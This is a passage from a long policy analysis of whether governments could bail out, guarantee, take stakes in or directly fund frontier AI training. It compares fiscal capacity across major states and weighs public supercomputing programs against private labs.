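National politics may also limit further help. Only 46 House Democrats voted for the Act, and Blum reports that any version was less likely to pass once Democrats took control in January 2027. A future Congress that wanted to give AI companies more help would have to justify it to voters, who already blame the industry for their electricity bills.

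## Rescues, guarantees and government stakes in AI companies

Faster permits and tax breaks can't save a company that has run out of money. If investors and lenders stopped funding AI companies, a government that wanted those companies to survive would have to lend to them, guarantee their loans, buy their shares or products, or loosen financial rules so that others would lend. Any of these measures could protect banks, data centers or a company without funding another, larger training run.

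Suppose a lab owes $30 billion that it can't pay, and also wants to carry out a $50 billion training run that would bring in $20 billion. If the government lends it $30 billion, the lab can repay its creditors and survive, but it then owes the government the same amount. The training run would still lose $30 billion, so it could go ahead only if somebody covered that loss too.

| Instrument | Who gets the money | What it mostly keeps going |
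|---|---|---|
| Loan | The company, and often its creditors soon after | The company, until repayment is due |
| Loan guarantee | Lenders, if the borrower defaults | Lending for data centers |
| Purchase commitment | The company, on delivery | Whatever the government orders, possibly a new model |
| Purchase of new shares | The company, with nothing to repay | The company, and perhaps its next training run |
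| Purchase of existing shares | The current shareholders | The share price |
| Looser financial rules | Nobody directly | Private lending |

### Overt and covert bailouts

*Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block, 1992) defines a bailout as government help intended to keep a business in financial distress from failing. A business is in distress if it probably can't meet its obligations in the near future. Help that healthy companies can also claim is an ordinary subsidy.

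The US government helped the carmaker Chrysler both overtly and covertly. Under a 1979 law, it guaranteed $1.2 billion of loans, which Chrysler repaid seven years early. The government also made $311 million from warrants (rights to buy Chrysler shares at a fixed price) that it had taken in return for the risk. The rescue of the savings and loan banks a decade later went much worse. In one estimate, congressional auditors put its cost at $335 billion to $370 billion through 1999.

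The covert help came through the tax system. In 1981 Congress let loss-making companies in effect sell their tax deductions for equipment to profitable ones, and Chrysler reported gains of $68.3 million from such deals over three years. A similar rule could help an AI company that owned its chips but had no profits from which to deduct their cost. The deductions on the $26 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt data center are worth up to $5.5 billion at the federal tax rate of 21 percent.

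Trade policy can have the same effect. In 1983 the Reagan administration raised tariffs on imported motorcycles with large engines. Harley-Davidson was the only American company that made such motorcycles. If competition had removed American AI labs' profits, a ban on Chinese open-weight models could similarly let the labs charge more.

Governments may find covert help tempting because it is hard to count. Block's later article, *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, predicts that indirect bailouts would continue even if Congress ruled out overt ones.

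A rescue can also make a company spend less. As a condition of Chrysler's rescue, Congress required its banks, workers, suppliers and others to contribute at least $1.43 billion in new money or concessions. When the government put about $50 billion into General Motors in 2009, the company closed factories and dropped several brands. A government that lends to a failing lab will probably want its money back, and postponing the next large training run is one of the quickest ways for the lab to save cash. A government with strategic aims could instead require the lab to go ahead with the run, but it would then have to fund the run as well as the rescue.

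### The "backstop" dispute of November 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied "Exactly", according to Common Dreams. Hours later she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point".

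Her original explanation of how a guarantee would help was sound. Storyboard18 reports that she expected it to lower interest costs and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's value that lenders will finance. Suppose lenders will finance 70 percent of a $38 billion data center, and the owner supplies the other $11.4 billion. If a guarantee persuaded them to finance 90 percent, the owner would need only $3.8 billion, and $11.4 billion would cover the owner's share of three such data centers.

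The government would spend nothing at first. But if the three data centers turned out to be worth half their cost, they would cover $57 billion of the $103 billion in loans, and the government would owe the lenders about $46 billion. A guarantee could therefore sustain more construction than any other instrument in the table, as long as the owners still expected enough customers to justify risking their own share of the cost.

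The White House rejected the idea the next day. David Sacks, its AI adviser at the time, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". His reason, quoted in Newsio (2025), was that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. Officials said there were no plans even to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

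Sam Altman also denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centers. "If we get it wrong, that's on us," he wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025). But in a letter to the White House nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2025), had asked for other help. He proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and server makers. He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment, partly to counter China.

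The credit is worth 35 percent of an investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If it covered the full cost of a one-gigawatt data center, it would save the owner $13.3 billion, more than the package of indirect subsidies in the previous section. Owners without profits could benefit too, because companies can claim the credit as a cash payment. Since healthy companies could claim it, the credit would be a bailout in Block's sense only if Congress extended it to save failing companies.

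Altman called government help for American industry and its supply chains "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI, PYMNTS reports. They differ because a factory that makes chips or transformers can serve many customers. But PYMNTS also mentions a September 2025 OpenAI paper that proposed federal guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and OpenAI would have been an obvious beneficiary.

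In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. She asked the White House whether it had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop". In January 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) listed OpenAI's repeated requests for public support and accused it of keeping profits private while the public bore the losses. The requests are documented, but they don't prove that OpenAI plans to become too big to fail, since companies of all kinds ask for tax credits.

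Less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* quotes his conclusion that the country "can't afford to go backwards". Fear of a recession is a common reason for a rescue, though Sacks didn't propose one.

### Government stakes

The US government already owned part of the chipmaker Intel, having bought about 10 percent for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The money came from grants that the government had promised Intel before the deal, so the government gained shares without adding much to Intel's funding. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, $8.9 billion would cover OpenAI's operating losses for less than eleven weeks.

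In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing, again in exchange for shares. These grants do supply capital, because the companies can spend the money on research and factories.

The following month, officials discussed taking stakes in AI labs for a different purpose. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that OpenAI would donate shares to the government, which would use them to set up an investment fund for the public. The fund might pay dividends to American households. Trump confirmed the talks on June 5 and said that "pieces could be given to the American public". That week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

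In July Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a US sovereign fund, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Days later Trump hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies but gave few details, according to *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) points out that no legal mechanism existed for either Trump's idea or Sanders's.

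A government stake in an AI company funds scaling only if the government buys new shares, though commentators often use the term for donated shares too. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion. If the government bought new shares for that amount, the money would cover OpenAI's operating losses for almost a year. If OpenAI gave the shares away, it would receive nothing.

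A donated stake could still make a later rescue more likely, because the government and every household expecting a dividend would lose money if the companies failed. Lenders might anticipate a rescue and charge less for loans, which would soften the labs' budget constraint before any lab needed one. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington.

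### Looser rules for data center debt

In a securitization, a company puts assets into a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and pays investors from the income the assets produce. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the organizers of many such deals to keep part of the risk, usually 5 percent, so that they would also lose money if the assets were bad.

On July 29, 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, agreed that certain data center bonds fall outside these rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins had asked for their view six days earlier. The rules cover assets that turn into cash within a fixed time, such as mortgages. A data center still exists after its owner has repaid the bonds, and investors depend on an operator to keep it full of customers.

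Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026) explains that organizers of these bond deals no longer have to keep a share of the risk or make certain disclosures. A partner at Latham argued that data center operators already keep a lot of the risk, because they couldn't get good credit ratings otherwise. The law firm Dechert sees the decision as confirming an approach that lawyers had used for years in other markets. It was more struck by how quickly the SEC staff replied, and infers that helping to finance data centers is a priority for them.

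The immediate effect on AI scaling is probably small. CRE Daily's *SEC Loosens Securitization Rules for Data Center Bonds* puts sales of data center bonds at $15.5 billion in 2025, about 2 percent of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. A 5 percent share of those bond sales is less than $800 million.

The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention* (2026) notes that the letter lists buildings, land, power and cooling among the assets but does not mention chips. Owners can borrow at most 70 percent of the appraised value in these deals. For a one-gigawatt data center with $12 billion of buildings and electrical equipment, that is about $8.4 billion. The owner would still have to finance $26 billion of computing equipment another way.

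Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer count the SEC's decision among the administration's favors to AI companies, and warn that it makes risky debt easier to spread through the financial system. The decision doesn't meet Block's definition of a bailout, since data center owners could still borrow in July. Their warning about debt is more persuasive, because if pension funds and insurers held much more of it, a crash in AI would hurt more people and the government would have a better reason to step in.

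### Would a rescue be justified?

The national-security argument is that the United States can't let its AI companies fail while China keeps building. Lehane noted in his letter that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. But if one company failed, its data centers and models would still exist. An American company can keep operating in bankruptcy while a court reduces its debts, and a rival could hire its researchers and buy its chips.

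Sacks's argument that others would take a failed company's place is therefore convincing if only one lab fails. Rescuing that lab would raise the country's chance of winning (p in the earlier formula) only slightly. His argument is much weaker if every lab loses its funding at once. The best Chinese model is only about three months behind, so China could catch up quickly if all the American labs stopped training larger models. But a government that wanted to prevent this would have to replace the whole industry's funding.

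Financial stability is a better-established reason for rescues. In *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, Casey and Posner (2015) examine the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 and earlier ones, and treat the effect of a failure on the wider economy as a major consideration. In *Bailouts and Financial Fragility*, Keister (2010) uses a model of banking to show that spending public money in a crisis can be efficient, but that banks take too much risk if they expect it. In the model, banning bailouts can still make matters worse, and a tax on banks' short-term debt works better than a ban.

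In a related model described by the Minneapolis Fed, the economist Javier Bianchi distinguishes rescues of a few chosen companies from rescues that cover everyone in a general crisis. General rescues encourage less recklessness because no company can trigger one by taking risks on its own. A bailout of OpenAI alone would be the selective, more harmful kind.

These arguments mainly support protecting banks and credit markets. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has been able to make emergency loans only through programs open to many borrowers, and not to save a single failing company. Even if it calmed a panic in the bond market, companies might not order new chips, and lenders who had just lost money on data centers might refuse to finance more of them.

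Opponents on the left argue mostly from the 2008 bank bailouts. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, argue that the Obama administration suffered politically because it seemed to have saved bankers and abandoned everyone else. Epstein and Jarsulic (2026), in *No More Bailouts*, object that banks take huge risks for private gain and leave taxpayers with the losses, and they worry about the large AI companies too. On November 20, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the advocacy group Revolving Door Project urged Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances.

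Many conservatives remember 2008 the same way. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) recalls that anger at the 2008 bailouts helped create the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and accuses Republicans of now leading the country toward another bailout. Opinion articles can't show how Congress would vote, but opposition from both sides would make an overt bailout hard to pass. That opposition would probably also push officials toward guarantees under existing programs, tax relief or lighter rules.

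Some people accept public support for AI companies but want the public to get something in return. In *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, Wheeler (2025) asks what the public should expect if it helps pay. Chrysler's warrants are one answer, because they let taxpayers share in the recovery without the government running the company.

Recent official statements don't settle what the government would do in a crisis. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He meant legal liability for harm, not loans. On November 12 the White House nevertheless urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer).

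Lenders to AI companies also have reason to doubt Sacks's promise of no rescue, even if he meant it, because such promises are easiest to make before a crisis. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

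## What major states could afford

A government that wanted to take over from private AI investors would need enough money as well as a reason to spend it. People often compare a national AI project to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which show roughly how much of its income the United States has been willing to spend on a single technology.

### A training run at Apollo's share of the economy

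In an essay for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine that the US government pools private companies' AI compute and invests as large a share of GDP as it did in the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, and the same share of 2025 GDP would be about $122 billion a year. NASA cost 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo, equivalent to about $244 billion. The NASA figure covers the whole agency, so it overstates the cost of the moon program itself.

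Suppose the government spends at Apollo's share for three years, with 80 percent of the money going to hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar, and Berg and Ho assume that this improves by 30 percent a year. Three years of purchases then buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much computing speed as the first year's alone. The chips run twice as fast when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. The training run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and achieves 40 percent of the chips' peak speed:

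0.8 × $244 billion × 3.99 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is about 240 times the compute of Grok 4. Spending at the Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much.

The run would use the chips for only 100 days. If the chips last five years, the run accounts for about $40 billion of the $732 billion total, and the government could use them for other work the rest of the time.

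Berg and Ho also estimate how large a run the government could do by pooling the chips that American companies already own or will buy anyway. Extrapolating from Nvidia's revenue, they estimate the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Using the precision and utilization from the formula above, I get about 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

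Pooling existing chips would cost the government much less than buying new ones, but it would hardly add to the world's compute. Berg and Ho expect pooling to give the largest project four to five times as much compute and to bring scaling forward by about a year. Scaling beyond that would require buying more chips.

### The power estimate

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts. They allow for newer chips that use less energy, add 10 percent for cooling and other overhead, and multiply by the 40 percent utilization.

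The last step is a mistake, or at least very optimistic. Utilization measures a chip's arithmetic speed, not power use. A chip that is waiting for data still draws power, as do its memory and network connections, so a cluster at 40 percent utilization uses far more than 40 percent of its rated power. Without that step, the project needs about 18.5 gigawatts. If the servers drew 80 percent of their rated power on average, it would need about 15.

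They conclude that the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply the whole project, but those plants would supply only about half of the 18.5 gigawatts it would need. Gas plants have recently cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt, so 18.5 gigawatts would cost $46 billion, or about 6 percent of the $732 billion. The government could afford the plants but might wait years for them.

A training run needs all its power in one place only if it runs at a single site. Epoch AI expects developers to spread large AI workloads over several data centers, and chips that companies have already installed have power at their current sites. Berg and Ho chose a single site as the hardest case.

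They also leave out the effect that such a large buyer would have on chip prices, and warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply just when the government most wanted it. Developers would also need time for smaller test runs. No such project had started by December 2026, so a government that still has to buy the chips can no longer meet the target of late 2027.

### One run or the whole build-out

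The US economy has grown since 2025. CRFB's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026), from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, implies a GDP of about $32.3 trillion. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would now be $129 billion a year, and Apollo's would be $258 billion. The four largest technology companies plan to spend nearly three times the Apollo figure in 2026, though not all of it on AI or in the United States.

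The table projects the cost of one frontier run and of the whole build-out. It starts with a $3 billion run on a $30 billion cluster, and with worldwide spending on AI data centers of $1 trillion a year. At each step, the compute for the largest run grows fourfold and chips improve by 30 percent, so the cluster costs about three times as much. Worldwide spending doubles at each step, slightly less than Epoch AI thinks the labs would need to keep up fourfold growth. The percentages are shares of current US GDP.

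| | Start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster for one frontier run | $30 billion (0.1%) | $90 billion (0.3%) | $280 billion (0.9%) | $870 billion (2.7%) |
| One year of the worldwide build-out | $1 trillion (3%) | $2 trillion (6%) | $4 trillion (12%) | $8 trillion (25%) |

The United States could pay for the next cluster with a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took, and for the one after that with roughly Apollo's share. The third cluster would cost about as much as the $885 billion that the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects for defense in 2026. Spread over three years, that would be about 0.9 percent of GDP a year. The third cluster could carry out a training run of roughly 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so its cost is reasonably comparable to Berg and Ho's $732 billion.

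If the government could rent the chips, it would need only about a tenth of these sums. Even the third run would then cost less than $90 billion.

The build-out is too expensive for the US government almost from the start. One year at the current level would cost about as much as the interest on the federal debt. After one doubling, the annual cost would equal the federal deficit, and after three it would exceed the entire federal budget of $7.4 trillion. If each doubling took a year and GDP grew by 6 percent a year, the last percentages in the table would be about a sixth lower, which would not change the conclusion.

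Sharing the cost with other countries would make the current level of spending easier to afford. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at about $126 trillion, so the build-out's present rate of $1 trillion a year is 0.8 percent of it. If every country contributed in proportion to its GDP, each would have to spend about the share that the United States spent on Apollo to maintain that rate.

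### How other states compare

The deficits in the next table are the IMF's April 2026 projections and include state and local governments. The 2025 defense figures come from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, and from the national shares in its *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026). India's GDP is an IMF estimate reported in Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*. Saudi Arabia's GDP is calculated from its military spending, which SIPRI puts at 6.5 percent of GDP. The other foreign GDP figures and all the foreign interest figures are rounded.

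| | GDP | Deficit, % of GDP | Debt interest, % of GDP | Defense | Apollo's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.3 trillion | 7.5 | 3.2 | $954 billion | $258 billion |
| European Union | $22 trillion | 3.3 (euro area) | 2 | $470 billion | $176 billion |
| China | $20 trillion | 8.2 | 1 | $336 billion | $160 billion |
| Japan | $4.4 trillion | 2.0 | 2 | $64 billion | $35 billion |
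| United Kingdom | $4.3 trillion | 3.9 | 3.5 | $90 billion | $34 billion |
| India | $4.15 trillion | 7.4 | 5 | $92 billion | $33 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | $1.3 trillion | 3.5 | 1 | $84 billion | $10 billion |

The European defense figure is spending by NATO's European members ($559 billion, according to StratPost's *SIPRI*) minus Britain's share. It includes a few non-EU countries, such as Turkey and Norway.

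Some of the deficits have grown since April. In October the IMF raised its figure for the US deficit to 8.5 percent (李 2026, *IMF警告*, Wallstreetcn). Saudi Arabia now expects a $65 billion deficit, about 5 percent of its GDP. The IMF counts China's deficit more narrowly in these figures than in its detailed reviews of the country.

Only the United States, the EU and China could pay for the $280 billion cluster without a wartime effort. The cluster would cost China 1.4 percent of GDP and the EU 1.3 percent. China may already be spending close to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Bank of America estimates Chinese government spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at 400 billion yuan, or about 0.3 percent of GDP, though the money went to many separate projects.

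Japan, the United Kingdom and India could each afford an $8 billion research program, which would cost them about 0.2 percent of GDP a year. But the $90 billion cluster would cost each about 2 percent, as much as Britain's or India's whole defense budget and considerably more than Japan's. These countries could pay to compete at the frontier of AI for a year or so and would then need partners.

GDP understates what Abu Dhabi could spend, because its three largest funds own assets worth about three times the annual output of the whole UAE. Saudi Arabia has smaller savings for its size but could borrow more, since its debt is only 32 percent of GDP. The $30 billion cluster would still cost Saudi Arabia more than 2 percent of GDP.

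### European gigafactories and other public computing programs

The EU's largest public program for AI compute is much smaller than the EU economy would allow. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, invited companies to bid on building as many as seven "AI gigafactories". According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the public money will total up to €10 billion and is expected to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

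The full €30 billion is about $35 billion, a little less than the price of one one-gigawatt data center. The four largest American companies spend that much in two and a half weeks. Divided equally among the gigafactories, the money would pay for about 130 megawatts at each, or 65,000 chips at 2 kilowatts per chip. A site of that size could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about fifteen weeks if it did nothing else.

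In practice, it would have many other uses. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites will serve researchers, public authorities and businesses, especially small ones. The winners should begin operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. If the compute used in frontier runs keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest run in late 2028 will use at least 64 times as much as Grok 4 did in mid-2025.

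The EU and its member states will pay by buying computing time in advance, much like the purchase commitments that could support an AI company in a slump. That reduces the risk for private investors, but they still have to supply two thirds of the money and find other customers. If private investors lost interest in AI, the €10 billion of public money would pay for about 300 megawatts.

eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that EU funding is limited to €1 billion for each of the three larger projects and €500 million for each of the other four. National governments would have to provide the other €5 billion, and finding it is taking time. Bids were due on November 12, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027, so that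 member states could finish their budget procedures. Most of the public money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

Europe would also depend on American suppliers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the sites, according to CDE Almería (2026), a Spanish documentation center on the EU.

Other middle powers have made similar choices. India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI program in 2024, and in 2025 the British government promised an extra £1 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold. Japan announced a larger package of more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) for chips and AI through fiscal 2030, though much of that is for chip factories. These programs can give universities and start-ups the compute to adapt models or train small ones, but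 none is large enough to sustain frontier training.

### What governments could borrow

The United States could borrow the $258 billion needed for an Apollo-sized AI project. This would increase the fiscal 2026 deficit of $1.99 trillion by 13 percent. The government ran a deficit of $409 billion in October alone, as Pringle (2026) reports in *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*.

At 5 percent, roughly the current rate on ten-year government bonds, the interest on $258 billion is about $13 billion a year. The federal government collects 16.7 percent of GDP in revenue, so GDP would have to be about 0.24 percent higher for the extra taxes to cover the interest. Anyone who expects AGI to transform the economy would consider that easy, but the spending can be credited only with growth beyond what private labs would have produced anyway.

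Borrowing for the whole build-out would be much riskier. It would push the federal deficit to about $3 trillion, or more than 9 percent of GDP. The United States borrowed more than that in the emergency of 2020, when its total government deficit was 14.1 percent of GDP according to the IMF, but interest rates were then close to zero. Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, reports that the average rate on federal debt has more than doubled since 2021 and that over $10 trillion of it comes due within a year.

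If the extra borrowing raised interest rates by half a percentage point, refinancing that $10 trillion would cost the government another $50 billion a year, as much as the interest on the $1 trillion it had borrowed for AI. The half point is only an example, but Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) find in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* that American long-term rates have become more sensitive to projected debt. They expect US interest payments to reach 5.7 percent of GDP in 2031, about as much as Social Security will cost.

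Smaller countries can reach the limit sooner. In September 2022 the British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts, a little under 2 percent of GDP, without explaining how it would pay for them. Bond prices fell so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene, and the prime minister resigned within weeks. The $90 billion cluster would cost Britain a slightly larger share of GDP, though investors might tolerate a one-time purchase better than permanent tax cuts.

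### What politics would allow

Congress votes each year on only about a quarter of the federal budget. The rest goes to interest and to programs that continue automatically, such as Social Security (House Budget Committee, 2026). The CBO projected that the part Congress votes on each year would total about $1.9 trillion in 2026. An Apollo-sized project would equal 14 percent of that amount, and the worldwide build-out would equal more than half.

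The comparison with the Manhattan Project also understates the political difficulty. In 1944 the federal government was spending more than 40 percent of GDP, mostly on the war, so a project that cost 0.4 percent of GDP took about 1 percent of the budget. The same share of GDP would now take 1.7 percent of the budget, in peacetime and under voters' scrutiny.

Governments do spend such sums when voters feel the need. In Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026), Rodrigo Valdes, the IMF's head of fiscal affairs, said governments had spent an average of about 0.5 percent of GDP on subsidies and tax cuts to hold down oil prices during the Iran war. That is a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. But voters notice cheaper fuel at once, and most would benefit from a training run only later, if at all. Valdes also listed defense, aging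 populations and climate change among the demands already straining budgets.

Before the midterm elections, Trump promised Americans a $5,000 "dividend" if Republicans won. Paying it to every adult would have cost about $1.3 trillion, more than a year of worldwide spending on the AI build-out. Republicans lost, so the dividend was never owed, but the promise shows how casually a politician can propose spending this much when the money goes to households.

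The defense budget is probably the best way to fund a large AI project. Congress approved over $1 trillion of military spending for 2026, compared with $954 billion the year before, according to a SIPRI researcher quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. The increase would pay for a one-gigawatt data center. A $90 billion cluster would take about 9 percent of the new total, which Congress might accept if it believed China was about to pull ahead in AI.

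A crash in AI would make all of this harder by reducing tax revenue. Federal revenue fell by about 18 percent between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2009, during the financial crisis. A fall half that size would now cost almost $490 billion a year, nearly twice Apollo's share. The government would also have to pay more unemployment benefits and might have to rescue lenders. A new program for AI data centers would have to compete with these needs for money, just after investors had decided that such data centers were unprofitable.

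A crash might make borrowing cheaper for the United States, since investors usually buy its bonds in a recession. Dabla-Norris and Valdes name heavy investment and hopes of AI-driven growth among the reasons for high interest rates, and a crash would weaken both. Chips would be cheaper too, so a president who wanted one more frontier training run could find it easier to finance than during the boom, but much harder to get through Congress. Britain or Saudi Arabia couldn't count on cheaper loans, because frightened investors don't reliably buy their bonds.

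## Whether state-directed programs could match private labs

A state that outspends a private lab can still end up with a weaker model. What matters is how much effective compute the money buys:

effective compute = budget × share spent on compute × FLOP per dollar × utilization × efficiency of training methods

Suppose a state program spends three times as much as a private lab and pays the same price for chips. But it uses them half as well, and its training methods are a third as efficient, so it needs three times as many FLOP to reach the same result. Compared with the lab, its effective compute is

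3 × ½ × ⅓ = ½

The state would have to spend six times as much as the lab to draw level.

The lag this represents depends on how fast training methods improve. If they become g times more efficient each year, a program with the same chips needs log 2 ÷ log g years to double its effective compute. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, which makes the lag 3.6 months.

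| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Basis | Lag at half the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of Epoch AI's 80 percent range | 12 months |
| 2.7-fold | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 8.4 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 months |
| 50-fold | Top of Epoch AI's range | 2.1 months |

The second row is an older estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model has needed to match a level that others had already reached. This describes developers who are catching up, so a state might match known abilities quickly and still find it hard to take the lead.

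All these figures are uncertain, because labs rarely publish their training compute and much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from training small models on the outputs of large ones, rather than from new algorithms. Still, a state program with a lag of 3.6 months would be slightly behind the best open-weight model, which the state could download for free.

By the same formula, a year's delay in methods sets a program back more than a year's delay in chips. The compute that a given sum buys grows by about 30 percent a year, so a program that buys its chips a year late gets roughly a quarter less. Epoch AI's best guess is that a program using year-old methods needs ten times the compute to get the same results. Even at the low end of Epoch's range, it needs twice the compute.

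### Procurement and the exascale computers

The US Energy Department's exascale program produced Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, three of the world's fastest scientific computers. In August 2019, the department announced the contract for El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and the machine reached first place in the TOP500 ranking in November 2024. In 2024, xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92 days.

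El Capitan, a government supercomputer, provided roughly two and a half times as much computing speed per dollar as Colossus, a private one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion, and finds that El Capitan had 22 percent of Colossus's performance at the arithmetic used in AI training. El Capitan cost about $600 million. It would still provide slightly more speed per dollar if its cost included a third of the $1.8 billion that the exascale program spent on research and software. The comparison is inexact because the Colossus figure rests on estimated market prices and the two machines use different chips.

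The public machines fell behind in size and timing. Aurora, at Argonne, was supposed to be ready in 2018, but Intel dropped the chip planned for it. Researchers got general access to a much larger redesigned machine only in January 2025. Pilz and colleagues find that the performance of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, xAI's second Memphis site had the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100 chips by late November 2026. That is about 33 times as much compute as El Capitan has.

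In 2019 the US government owned the leading AI supercomputer, Summit, a machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At 20 percent utilization, Summit could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about five days. The government used it, as intended, for many separate scientific projects, none of which involved building a large general-purpose language model. A state program needs both chips and someone with the authority to set other projects aside.

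The department's newer plans depend heavily on private money. In July 2026, nine months after announcing Solstice, Argonne was still asking companies how they could help build a center with 100,000 chips. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private financing over 18 months. If investors had already given up on AI, this public project could stall along with the private ones. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that xAI planned to take its second Memphis site from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power in 12 months, though other companies' sites take up to 3.6 years.

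Smaller public machines are easier to finance but matter less at the frontier. The Energy Department's new Lux computer, which entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November, is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Europe's LUMI AI system should start running in 2027 and will cost €388 million (Rißka, *LUMI AI Factory*), about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in four days.

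### What NASA's rules would have added to a rocket

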